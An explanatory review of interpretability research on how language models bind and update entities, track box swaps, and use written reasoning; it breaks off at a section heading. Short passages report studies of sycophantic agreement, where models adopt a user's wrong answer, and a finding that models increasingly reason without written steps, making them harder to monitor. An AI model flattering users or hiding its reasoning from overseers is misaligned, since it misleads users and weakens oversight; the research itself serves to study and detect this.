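In a relative arrangement, the representation of the same information changes whenever the speaker changes. This could confuse the model about who said what, but only behavioural tests can show whether it does. The model may still have a fixed record of the speaker, because the probes read characters' traits, not who made each statement. It could also recover the source of a statement by looking back at the turn it came from.

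### A conjecture about sycophancy and deception

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could matter for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and for deception. Both might require a model to represent what is true together with what someone else believes. If the model represents these in separate slots, researchers might be able to detect when its answer differs from what it represents internally. They might also detect hidden sycophancy if a user's opinion appears on the assistant's tokens and affects an answer that is supposed to be independent.

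This is a conjecture, since their experiments involved characters' traits, not conflicting beliefs. Finding the opinion would also not be enough, because their results show that the model often does not use what is in the prior-entity slot.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced how a user's opinion affects an answer, using multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to influence the last token's activations around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onwards. Switching off a few early attention heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion.

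So a user's opinion can reach the token where the assistant answers and change what it retrieves, as the conjecture requires. But Chen and colleagues did not look for slots. The heads that carried the opinion did not strongly encode the correct answer, so there is no sign that they represent both views at once. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. A detector for only the user's stated opinion would miss such cases.

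Sycophancy may not depend on representing the user's perspective. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models also adopt false claims from experts, reference works and search tools, and do so more often than they adopt them from users. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, or that only a private grader would, made little difference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent, but Opus also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources far less often (27 against 98 per cent).

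Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. On this account, the model treats an unsupported claim as stronger evidence than it is, and it could do so without keeping a separate record of what the user believes.

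## What happens inside a model when a binding changes?

Suppose that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the contents of Box R and Box S, and a model must then say what is in Box R. The activations at "Box R contains a rabbit" still bind the rabbit to Box R, because a transformer can't change its activations at earlier tokens.

The model could still reach the right answer in two ways. In *incremental tracking*, it works out the new contents of all three boxes as it reads about the swap and stores them at that sentence or just after it. It then only has to look up Box R to answer the question. In *query-time tracking*, it leaves the original records unchanged, stores little more than the fact that a swap took place, and works out what Box R contains when it reaches the question.

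An incremental tracker updates its record after each event, so a mistake in processing one event carries into later answers. A query-time tracker instead has to combine the original record with all the relevant events each time it answers.

### Searching for a picture of all the boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for an updated picture of this kind in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used a version of Kim and Schuster's seven-box task that ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on the residual stream at the last token, one for each of 100 possible objects. *Global* probes were trained to predict which box an object was in, if any, while *local* probes were trained to predict only whether it was in the box named in the prompt.

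For objects that the text mentioned, CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 30 per cent accuracy in every layer, against about 12 per cent for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. A third set of probes could detect whether the text had mentioned an object, so the last token carried information about objects in other boxes, but not about which boxes they were in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

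The gap between 30 and 90 per cent overstates the case for query-time tracking. Choosing among eight options is harder than choosing between two, and a local probe can score well by nearly always answering "no", because most of the objects are in other boxes. A better test is how well probes identify the objects that are in the box. *Recall* is the share of these objects that the probes find, and *precision* is the share of the probes' "yes" answers that are right. For CodeLlama, the results depended on where the probes read:

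| Token | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the final prompt | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last token of the prompt | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probes identify a box's contents well only at the last token. This supports the view that the model assembles the contents at the very end.

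Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant events in parallel at that point, rather than replaying them in order with each layer applying another operation. If it replayed them in order, earlier states of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, earlier states were readable in about the same layers as the final one, only less accurately, and they share many objects with it anyway.

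Small models trained only on permutations can work through changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the texts name each object that an operation affects, which reduces the need to work out intermediate states.

### Adding an object creates a second record

CodeLlama processes "Put the watch into Box 1" much as it would an opening statement that the watch is in Box 1. Tang and colleagues traced the circuit of attention heads that retrieves an added object and compared it with the one that retrieves an object from the opening description. Both circuits have the four stages that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues had found for boxes whose contents never change.

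The two circuits shared many of the heads that act at the last token, but few of those that act at the box numbers. Still, the heads that first connect an object to its box could largely replace their counterparts in the other circuit. Both circuits also used nearly the same directions in the activations to pass on an object's position.

A box can therefore have two records, one from the description and one from the operation, and a complete answer needs both. CodeLlama often used only one, typically listing either everything from the description or everything from the operation. After a single addition, it listed the exact contents 19 per cent of the time. It found 66 per cent of the objects it should have listed, and 91 per cent of the objects it did list were correct. These partial answers contain nothing false, but they mislead a reader who takes them as complete.

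### Removing an object marks it everywhere

After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has to avoid naming the jar when asked what Box 2 contains, even though an earlier statement bound the jar to that box. Tang and colleagues compared how CodeLlama ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removed it. Removing the object from the box in the question lowered its rank, and removing it from another box lowered its rank by less.

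Probes could detect the removal at two tokens, "jar" and "2". To find out which one the model used, the researchers erased the directions that the probes read. Erasing them at "jar" in early layers made CodeLlama list the jar again. Erasing them at "2" had no such effect, even across many layers. The signal the model uses, which the researchers call a *remove tag*, therefore marks the object, not the pairing of object and box.

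Word order may help to explain this. In these texts the object comes before the box number, so a tag formed when the model processes "jar" cannot depend on which box follows. The corresponding tag for an added object has its clearest effect at the box number, where the model has processed both the object and the box. Using sentences like "From Box 2, remove the jar" could test whether the order matters.

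Moving an object combines the two operations. Given "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model puts a remove tag on the apple and a tag at Box 1 marking the apple as now there. If the question is about Box 1, the second tag has to outweigh the first. It is unclear how it does so, because Tang and colleagues could not find the circuit that reads the remove tag.

### Three failures this predicts

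A tag that ignores the box works in the standard task, where each object is in only one place. If the jar leaves Box 2, no other box contains a jar. Tang and colleagues predicted that models would fail when an object should remain in a box despite a removal elsewhere in the text. They wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table gives shortened examples and shows how often each model wrongly left the object out:

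| Text | Correct answer | Answer with a global tag | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | no hat | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. Take the pill out of Box 0. What is in Box 3? | jar, pill | jar | 56% | 27% |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | apple, peach | apple | 62% | 1% |

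The first case is the least clear, because a reader might assume that whoever wrote "Box 0" meant Box 3. That explanation doesn't work for the second case, where Box 0 does contain a pill. The model attached a real event to the wrong box, and this binding failure caused its answer, "jar", which looks like a simple omission.

The third case also depends on order, since the peach goes into Box 0 after it is removed from Box 1. Llama was almost always right, so in that model, adding an object later can override its remove tag.

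Next, the researchers erased the remove tag for the texts on which the models had failed. In the first case, erasing it at the best layer restored the missing object in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 per cent of Llama's. In the second case, the figures were 73 and 74 per cent. In the third case, the figure for CodeLlama was only 24 per cent. Llama's was 50 per cent, but this means little because Llama had failed on only about three texts.

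Cancelling the tag doesn't indicate which event came last, which is probably why it repairs so few failures in the third case. It also isn't a general remedy, because someone has to know which removal to cancel. If the removal was genuine, cancelling its tag makes the model treat the object as still there.

### A swap changes where the model looks

A sentence such as "Swap the items of Box R and Box S" names no object, so there is nothing for the model to tag as removed. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, propose that the model keeps the original binding IDs and changes only which ID it looks up. If the swapped boxes have IDs i and j, a question about a box with ID k leads to the object with ID ρ(k):

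ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

In the opening example, Box R and the rabbit have ID 0, Box S and the sock have ID 1, and Box T and the toy have ID 2. After the swap, when asked about Box R, the model goes from ID 0 to ID 1 and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first placed it in Box S. When asked about Box T, it still uses ID 2 and retrieves the toy.

Patching experiments on Gemma 2 9B fit this account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. The researchers also replaced the activations at the full stop after the swap with those from a text with a different arrangement. This mostly affected the answer for one box, although it should have changed the answers for all three if that token had held the updated arrangement. Patching the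 last token of the prompt had a stronger effect on all three.

They then searched for the attention heads responsible. Gemma ranked the correct object first 89 per cent of the time with only 38 of its 672 heads active and the rest fixed at their average output. The full model scored 100 per cent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, about chance for three objects. In three other models, circuits of 40 to 83 heads recovered most or all of the full model's accuracy.

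One group of these heads controls which position the model attends to. Researchers copied the group's attention pattern from a text with the answer in the first position into a text with the answer in the second. The score of the first object in the receiving text rose by 6.79. In a control where the texts differed only in their objects, copying the pattern raised the score of the source text's object by just 0.26, so the pattern passed on a position rather than the object itself.

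### Gemma and Llama match IDs differently

If these heads find the object by matching IDs, changing the ID in the query should send attention to the wrong place, and so should changing the IDs in the keys. Changing both should restore the match. Oh and Demberg measured how far each change shifted attention towards the wrong ID, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no shift:

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
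|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Both Gemma models show the predicted cancellation, although the effects in the larger one are small. In the Llama models, changing the keys shifts attention, but changing the query does too little to undo that shift. The models seem to follow the same strategy with different internal codes, and a tool built to correct bindings in one family may not work in the other.

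The main experiments used three boxes, one swap and single-token objects. The tracing results also held with five boxes and a second, irrelevant swap. Oh and Demberg did not test additions or removals, or several swaps that affect the same box.

### What the event leaves behind

Both studies find that models do most of the processing when they reach the question, and that they retrieve objects from where the text first mentions them. The studies differ on what an event changes, since a removal marks an object while a swap redirects the model's search for one. The swap results also suggest that naming the objects is not the only reason models delay the processing, because these models delayed it even when the operation named none.

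Both results are consistent with the model storing something about the new state when it reads an operation. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, separated what a model stores from what it uses. They let a model read a description of some boxes and then "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They then hid the description and asked what was in one of the boxes, so the answer could come only from the activations at the swap sentence, which names no objects.

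Three unmodified models answered at most 6 per cent of these questions. The researchers then trained a small add-on that changed how the model read the stored activations but not the activations themselves. With it, the models answered 75 to 100 per cent. After the same training with the description visible, they answered at most 25 per cent. The stored activations for the swap sentence therefore already contained information about the objects, which the unmodified models barely used.

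In a similar task with computer code, the add-on could recover the values of variables involved in an operation but not those of other variables. The model stores a local record of the event rather than the state of the whole world. Tang and colleagues may have missed such records because their probes of the operations read only the last layer. Wu and Shomali found the record mainly in layers 12 to 15 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

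Another experiment shows how the unmodified model uses this record. A program sets b to 18 and c to 20, and then sets a to b + 1, so a should be 19. The researchers replaced the activations at the last operation with those from a version that set a to c + 1. Llama answered 21 in 64 per cent of cases. When the researchers also hid the line that gave c its value, it never answered 21. The model had used the record to select which line to read, much as a lookback uses a pointer.

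The add-on may do some calculation itself instead of only reading a stored value, and it failed on numbers outside its training range. The experiments also involved one update at a time.

A newer model may carry more of the state forward. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave Gemma 4 26B short histories with two swaps. They replaced its activations at the last swap with those from a history with a different first swap. This moved 28 to 59 per cent of its answers towards the other history, compared with 13 to 39 per cent for a sham replacement. The model still reported the first swap correctly, so it had not misread the text. The activations at the last swap must have contained some of the earlier change. The high rate for the sham makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the result could come from a local record like the one Wu and Shomali describe.

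### Replaced values in conversation

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open models on dialogues in which a user asks for a service, such as a booking, and sometimes revises a detail. Just before the model acted, probes could identify a particular value only 18 to 31 per cent of the time. As with the boxes, the value became easier to read once the researchers gave the model the name of the detail it needed next, and the probes' success rate rose to 62 to 94 per cent.

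After a revision, the old value remained readable where the user had first stated it. Blocking attention to that mention reduced the model's preference for the old value, but by less than half as much as when the value was still current. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the mention of the new one. The other four showed no clear difference.

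A model may have the current value available and still answer with an old one. Guo and colleagues tested this on dialogues where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had answered with an outdated preference. A probe of the final layer gave the current preference an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when the labels were randomly reassigned. Qwen's attention was also weighted more towards the old values when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

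Their mathematical account explains how many old values can win together. If one attention head gives the current value a score of s and each of k old values a score of 0, the current value's share of the attention is:

eˢ / (eˢ + k)

With an illustrative score of s = 1, the current value receives 73 per cent of the attention against one old value, 25 per cent against eight and 4 per cent against 64. The current value has the highest score in all three cases, but the old values together receive most of the attention when there are eight or 64 of them.

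The text after an update also matters. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Guo and colleagues replaced the key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93 per cent of failures when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9 per cent when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

### Do frontier models work the same way?

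None of these studies examined the internals of a leading closed model. Part of the account should still apply to any transformer that reads in one direction, because later text cannot change its activations at earlier statements. But Dokme and Heck point out that the architecture allows a model to assemble the current state at a later token. Whether it does depends on what it learns.

The global remove tag may be common but weaker in better models. Tang and colleagues found signs of it in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, including some without training on code. Llama-3.1-70B made far fewer of the predicted errors than CodeLlama-13B, though the two differ in training as well as size. Most of the experiments gave the models no worked examples. Without them, Llama correctly listed the contents of only 29 per cent of boxes that had changed once. With two examples it was right on 91 per cent,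 but the researchers warn that such examples may change the mechanism.

The evidence for frontier systems is behavioural. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often lost track of items in Guo and colleagues' long logs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the closed frontier models it tested could reliably track variables whose new values depend on their old ones. Neither could open models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which update a running state as they process text.

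Query-time tracking could cause these failures, but so could incremental tracking if occasional mistakes accumulate. The three removal tests would reveal more about the remove tag, and they need only ordinary prompts. A frontier model that regularly dropped the second pill would probably be using something like a global tag. A model that passed might be tracking states incrementally, but it could also be using a tag specific to each box.

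## Why are long chains of updates hard, and does written reasoning help?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. A longer text gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. This limit applies whether the model updates its record as it reads or works out the changes only when it reaches the question.

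### Five cups

Suppose five cups hide five objects, and someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time:

| Swap | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | bead | coin | die | key | ring |
| Cups 1 and 3 | die | coin | bead | key | ring |
| Cups 3 and 5 | die | coin | ring | key | bead |
| Cups 2 and 4 | die | key | ring | coin | bead |
| Cups 1 and 2 | key | die | ring | coin | bead |

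The instructions never name the objects, and the order of the swaps matters. If the first two had happened in reverse order, they would have left the bead in cup 3 instead of cup 5.

The simplest method is to process one swap per layer, but a long chain can have more swaps than the model has layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains the limit. Each new arrangement depends on the previous one, and information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each arrangement must therefore be computed at least one layer above the last, so a model with 64 layers could process at most 64 swaps this way.

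A faster method combines swaps before applying them. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of cup 3 to cup 1, those of cup 5 to cup 3, and those of cup 1 to cup 5. The last two move the contents of cup 4 to cup 1, those of cup 1 to cup 2, and those of cup 2 to cup 4. A model can work out both rearrangements at the same time and then combine them, which gives the last row of the table. The number of rounds of combining grows slowly with the number of swaps. Four swaps take two rounds, eight take three and 1,024 take ten.

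### What the theory rules out

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, set out why no fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for every sequence of swaps. The argument has three steps:

1. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve only problems in a class known as TC⁰. These are the problems that a network of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.
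2. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in a class known as NC¹, where the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.
3. If a transformer could track the five cups through every possible sequence, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class.

Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the result depends on that assumption. Merrill and colleagues also extended the limit to common state-space models, such as Mamba. These models carry a running state from token to token, so some researchers had expected them to track changes better.

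The result applies to a model that must be right about every sequence of every length. It doesn't establish how many swaps a particular model can handle, and a model with dozens of layers can perform many rounds of combining. The result also holds only for five or more objects, because the problem for four or fewer belongs to an easier complexity class.

Ordinary stories seldom have this structure, because most of their sentences state the new situation outright. If Lila puts a letter in a bag, a reader knows where the letter is without tracking where it was before. Merrill and colleagues give an everyday exception in which five people trade coins, and a long enough series of such trades would be as hard to follow as the cups.

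*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels by how much the new value depends on old ones. The table adds an everyday example of each. The theory column describes a transformer with an idealised form of attention, and the last column covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models:

| Update | Example | Is a fixed number of layers enough in theory? | Frontier models on long inputs |
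|---|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | Ann was born in Leeds. | Yes | Accurate |
| A new value replaces the old one | Ann moves to Paris. | Yes | Accurate |
| The new value depends on the old one | Ann gains three points. | Yes | At chance |
| Entities exchange values | Ann and Ben trade coats. | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | At chance |

The models' accuracy fell to chance on the last two levels somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theoretical limit could help explain the failures on exchanges, but not those on the third level, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in theory. However, training may never produce such a transformer.

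### Two algorithms that small models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined what training does find. They trained small models, some from scratch and some already pretrained, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every step. They learned one of two methods:

- The *associative algorithm* is the method of combining neighbours described above. Each layer roughly doubles the number of rearrangements that the model has combined.
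- The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then combines neighbours to choose among the rest. The example above has four swaps, an even number, so 60 of the 120 possible arrangements remain.

The researchers used patching and probes to tell the methods apart. For the patching test, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen token, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer returned.

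The stretch that Li and colleagues had to restore grew exponentially with each layer, as both algorithms predict. It would have grown by one token per layer if a model processed one rearrangement per layer. In some models, restoring the activations in a middle region recovered part of the arrangement but not whether it was even or odd, which is a sign of the parity-associative algorithm. Probe results supported this division between models, because probes could detect whether the arrangement was even or odd from early layers in the parity-associative models, but at most from the final layer in the others. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the rearrangements one by one.

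Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Models with the associative algorithm usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. The parity-associative models failed on the full arrangement first, so over a further range of lengths their answers could be wrong but still have the correct parity (even or odd).

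Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the other one. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. The order of the training data could also determine which algorithm a model learned, so two models with the same design and the same training accuracy may fail on chains of different lengths.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that models gather the relevant events in parallel once the question appears, because the tasks differ. The operations in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* name their objects. Mozer and colleagues explain that some long series of updates reduce to one simple function of the starting state and all the events, so a model can skip the states in between. Rearrangements of unnamed objects are harder to reduce this way. Li and colleagues also trained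 their models on every intermediate arrangement, which ordinary text rarely includes, and they leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in natural language.

A model that delays working out the swaps until the question is still limited by its depth. After one swap, it only has to redirect one search. But when several swaps involve the same box, each redirection depends on the result of another, so the model needs either more layers or a way to combine the swaps.

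### Writing the state after each update

*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. It gets round the depth limit because each token that the model writes becomes part of its input, where the lowest layer can read it. For the five cups, it works like this:

1. The model reads the starting arrangement and the first swap, and writes the new arrangement: die, coin, bead, key, ring.
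2. For the next swap, it finds this line, exchanges the entries for cups 3 and 5, and writes the result.
3. It repeats this for each remaining swap.
4. To answer a question about any cup, it looks at the last line.

The hundredth swap needs no more layers than the first, so the model does a hundred short computations instead of one long one. In a separate 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states if it can write a number of tokens proportional to the length of its input. The five cups are such a machine, with one state for each of their 120 possible orders.

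Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured the gain on 25 open models. Each problem gave four letters in four numbered boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps. In one condition the model wrote the full arrangement after every swap, and in another it had to answer at once. Guessing would be right 4.2 per cent of the time. The table shows accuracy for some of the models:

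| Model | 2 swaps, no written steps | 4 or more swaps, no written steps | 24 swaps, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3% | 5.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3% | 5.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 3.7% | 42.0% |

Without written steps, every model was guessing after four swaps. The theorem about five objects can't explain this, since there were only four objects. Transformers can learn to track much longer sequences without writing anything. The Pythia model that Li and colleagues mostly used has only 160 million parameters, but it learned to process close to 100 rearrangements when trained on that task alone. General-purpose models of up to 14 billion parameters evidently don't learn such an algorithm from ordinary training, and writing out the steps lets them manage without it.

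The format of the written steps matters too. In Xin's pilot tests, the boxes had no labels, and small models got almost every step wrong. Xin then labelled each position and had the models restate each swap before writing the new arrangement. With this format, the models no longer had to count along the line to tell which entry belonged to which box.

A model can also return a state to its lower layers without writing it out. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that passes internal states forward as it reads. On tracking tasks with more updates than in training, it was more accurate than the same base model trained to write out its reasoning.

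### How a written state carries an error forward

A model that works from its last written line carries forward any mistake in it. Suppose that after the second swap, a model writes "die, coin, key, ring, bead", with the key and the ring in each other's places. If it then carries out the last two swaps correctly, it finishes with "ring, die, key, coin, bead", which puts the key in cup 3 instead of cup 1. Someone who checks only the last two steps won't find the error.

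Xin tested this by replacing one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong one and letting the model continue. Qwen3-14B carried the error through to its answer 99.6 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 12B 98.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 72.5 per cent. No model returned to the correct arrangements more than 6 per cent of the time. When the better models did not carry the error through, they mostly made a different mistake.

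Small error rates compound over a long chain of updates. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, makes its mistakes independently and never repairs them. It will have a correct arrangement 79 per cent of the time after 24 steps, but only 37 per cent of the time after 100. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the figure for 100 steps is 90 per cent.

Models may repair more errors in other settings. Xin ran the Qwen3 models with their longer reasoning mode switched off, and the worked examples in the prompt only listed steps, without checking them. Xin also cites a study of mathematical reasoning by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which inserted errors reduced accuracy much less in larger models than in smaller ones. A mathematical problem often has a second route to the answer, but a model can check an arrangement of boxes only by going back to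 an earlier line and redoing the swaps.

A model can also write down the correct state and then fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again, although the chosen number was still in its input.

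Written notes help little if the model can't tell which part of the text they refer to. Dai and Fan asked models to count long rows of identical items, and compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used about 224 times as many tokens in the median pair, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Reasoning did help severalfold on object tracking. Dai and Fan explain that a model can name a tracked object and find it again, but a running count written partway along a row of identical items has nothing to mark where it belongs. A log that repeats "swap 1 and 2" many times could cause the same problem unless the model numbers the steps.

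Full records are also long. Restating every slot after each operation in Guo and colleagues' warehouse and software logs would take 32,768 entries, more than some models have room to write. Writing only the changed slots would be shorter, but the model would have to find the latest entry for each slot among many old ones, which brings back the problem of proactive interference.

### Correct answers without written steps

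Xin's results suggest that for long chains of swaps, the written steps determine the answer, so a person or program can read them to find the line where a binding went wrong. This holds only while models need to write out the steps. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported that this need is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

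According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

Solving a mathematics problem differs from tracking a chain of swaps, so a model that can do the first without written steps may still need them to follow hundreds of updates. But most texts contain far fewer updates, and even Qwen3-14B could often track two swaps without writing. When a frontier model reports who holds the lease after a few handovers, it may have worked out the answer without written steps. If the answer is wrong, there may be no written record of which handover the model got wrong.

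## Which reasoning failures are really binding failures?

A model can get a question about several people wrong without mixing them up. In this puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies:

"Ann tells the truth. Ben says that Ann lies. Cara says that Ben lies. Does Cara tell the truth?"

The answer is yes. Ben's claim about Ann is false, so Ben lies, and Cara is right about him. At least four different mistakes lead to "no":

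| Stage | A mistake that leads to "no" | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model takes Ben's claim to be that Ann tells the truth. | Show the model only that sentence and ask what Ben claims. |
| Storage | The activations contain both claims but not who made which, and the model guesses that Cara said Ann lies. | Train a probe to read each person's claim from the activations. |
| Retrieval | The activations link Cara to her claim, but the model retrieves Ben's claim instead. | Repeat Cara's claim just before the question. |
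| Use | The model has every claim right but concludes that Cara lies because Ben does. | State that Ben lies and that Cara says so, then ask about Cara. |

Only the mistakes in storage and retrieval are binding failures. The checks are imperfect, because a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't decode, and repeating a claim could compensate for a failure of either storage or retrieval. A model can also misbind and still answer correctly. If Cara had said that Ben tells the truth, the right answer would be "no", and a model that swapped the two claims would still answer "no".

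### Pairings that a model holds but does not report

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often a model that answers wrongly still holds the right pairing. They gave 16 open models lists that randomly paired eight nouns with eight action words. After 64 random tokens, each model had to give the action word for one noun. They then used a probe to try to read the right action word from the activations at the last token.

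Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On those errors, the probe found the right action 32 per cent of the time on average, against 12.5 per cent for a random choice among the eight actions. The figure was 65 per cent for OPT-1.3B but below 10 per cent for the two smallest models. When the list stayed the same but the question was about a different noun, the probe's output tended to change to match, so it was not just picking up the most recent word.

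They also shifted the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 0.7 to 43 percentage points, although it turned some right answers into wrong ones. Random shifts of the same size repaired far fewer errors.

In these cases the model had stored the pairing, and the right action had reached the token where the model answers. The model still gave a different action, so the failure occurred somewhere between retrieval and use. But the probe also failed on most of the errors, and those could have come from any stage.

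The result may not extend to bindings that change. When a later instruction replaced a pairing, the probe did little better than chance on Pythia-1.4B's errors. But Guo and colleagues had found that two larger models usually held the current value even when they answered with an old one.

### No answer, or the wrong one

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses the term *procedural hallucination* for a failure to report a value that the prompt fully determines. In its opening example, a model correctly counts the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter, but gives a final answer of 6 or 8 when the written working gets long. The researchers attribute this error to the model reporting a different count that appears in its working.

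The main experiments are simpler because the text states the value, so the model has nothing to compute. In one task, KEY1 is "apple", KEY2 is "banana", and the model must return KEY1's value. In the other, a single key receives three values in turn, and the model must return the first. Filler separates the values from each other and from the question. The correct answer is one of about 50 candidate words.

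The researchers sort errors using the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

Gate gap = highest score of any candidate − highest score of any other token

Value gap = score of the right candidate − highest score of any other candidate

Suppose "banana" scores 9, "apple" 7 and "the" 6. The gate gap is 3 and the value gap is −2, so the model writes "banana", which is a candidate but the wrong one. The paper calls this a binding error. If "the" scored 10, the gate gap would be −1 and the model would write "the". This is a gating error, in which the model does not enter "answer mode".

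| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors that were wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First of three values | 256 | 4.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | First of three values | 256 | 80.1% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two keys | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First of three values | 2,048 | 0.1% | 53.9% |

Wrong candidates make up most of the errors in every row, but this depends heavily on the filler, which repeated the competing value 12 times. With 1,024 tokens of this filler, Qwen2.5-3B got every two-key question wrong, and 97 per cent of its errors were wrong candidates. When the filler repeated a single token instead, the model again got every question wrong, but all of its errors were gating errors.

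The paper's term "binding error" also covers more than misbinding. In the three-value task, all the values belong to the same key, so a model that wrongly gives the last one has the right key but the wrong position in the order. This error resembles interference from old values, except that a newer value displaces the correct one.

The earlier finding that a probe could recover the right answer in 73.9 per cent of wrong-candidate errors came from the two-key task with 256 tokens of filler. With 512 tokens, the figure fell to 39.0 per cent. This is still far above the 2 per cent expected from guessing, but the drop suggests that fewer of the errors in longer texts occur because the model fails to use a right answer that is present.

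With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can answer such questions, but not that the original pairing survived, since the model could have copied the nearest restatement. The researchers designed controls with irrelevant and false restatements but did not report results for them. Restating the value did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the three-value task with 2,048 tokens of filler, because the model had stopped giving any candidate value.

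### Puzzles in speech

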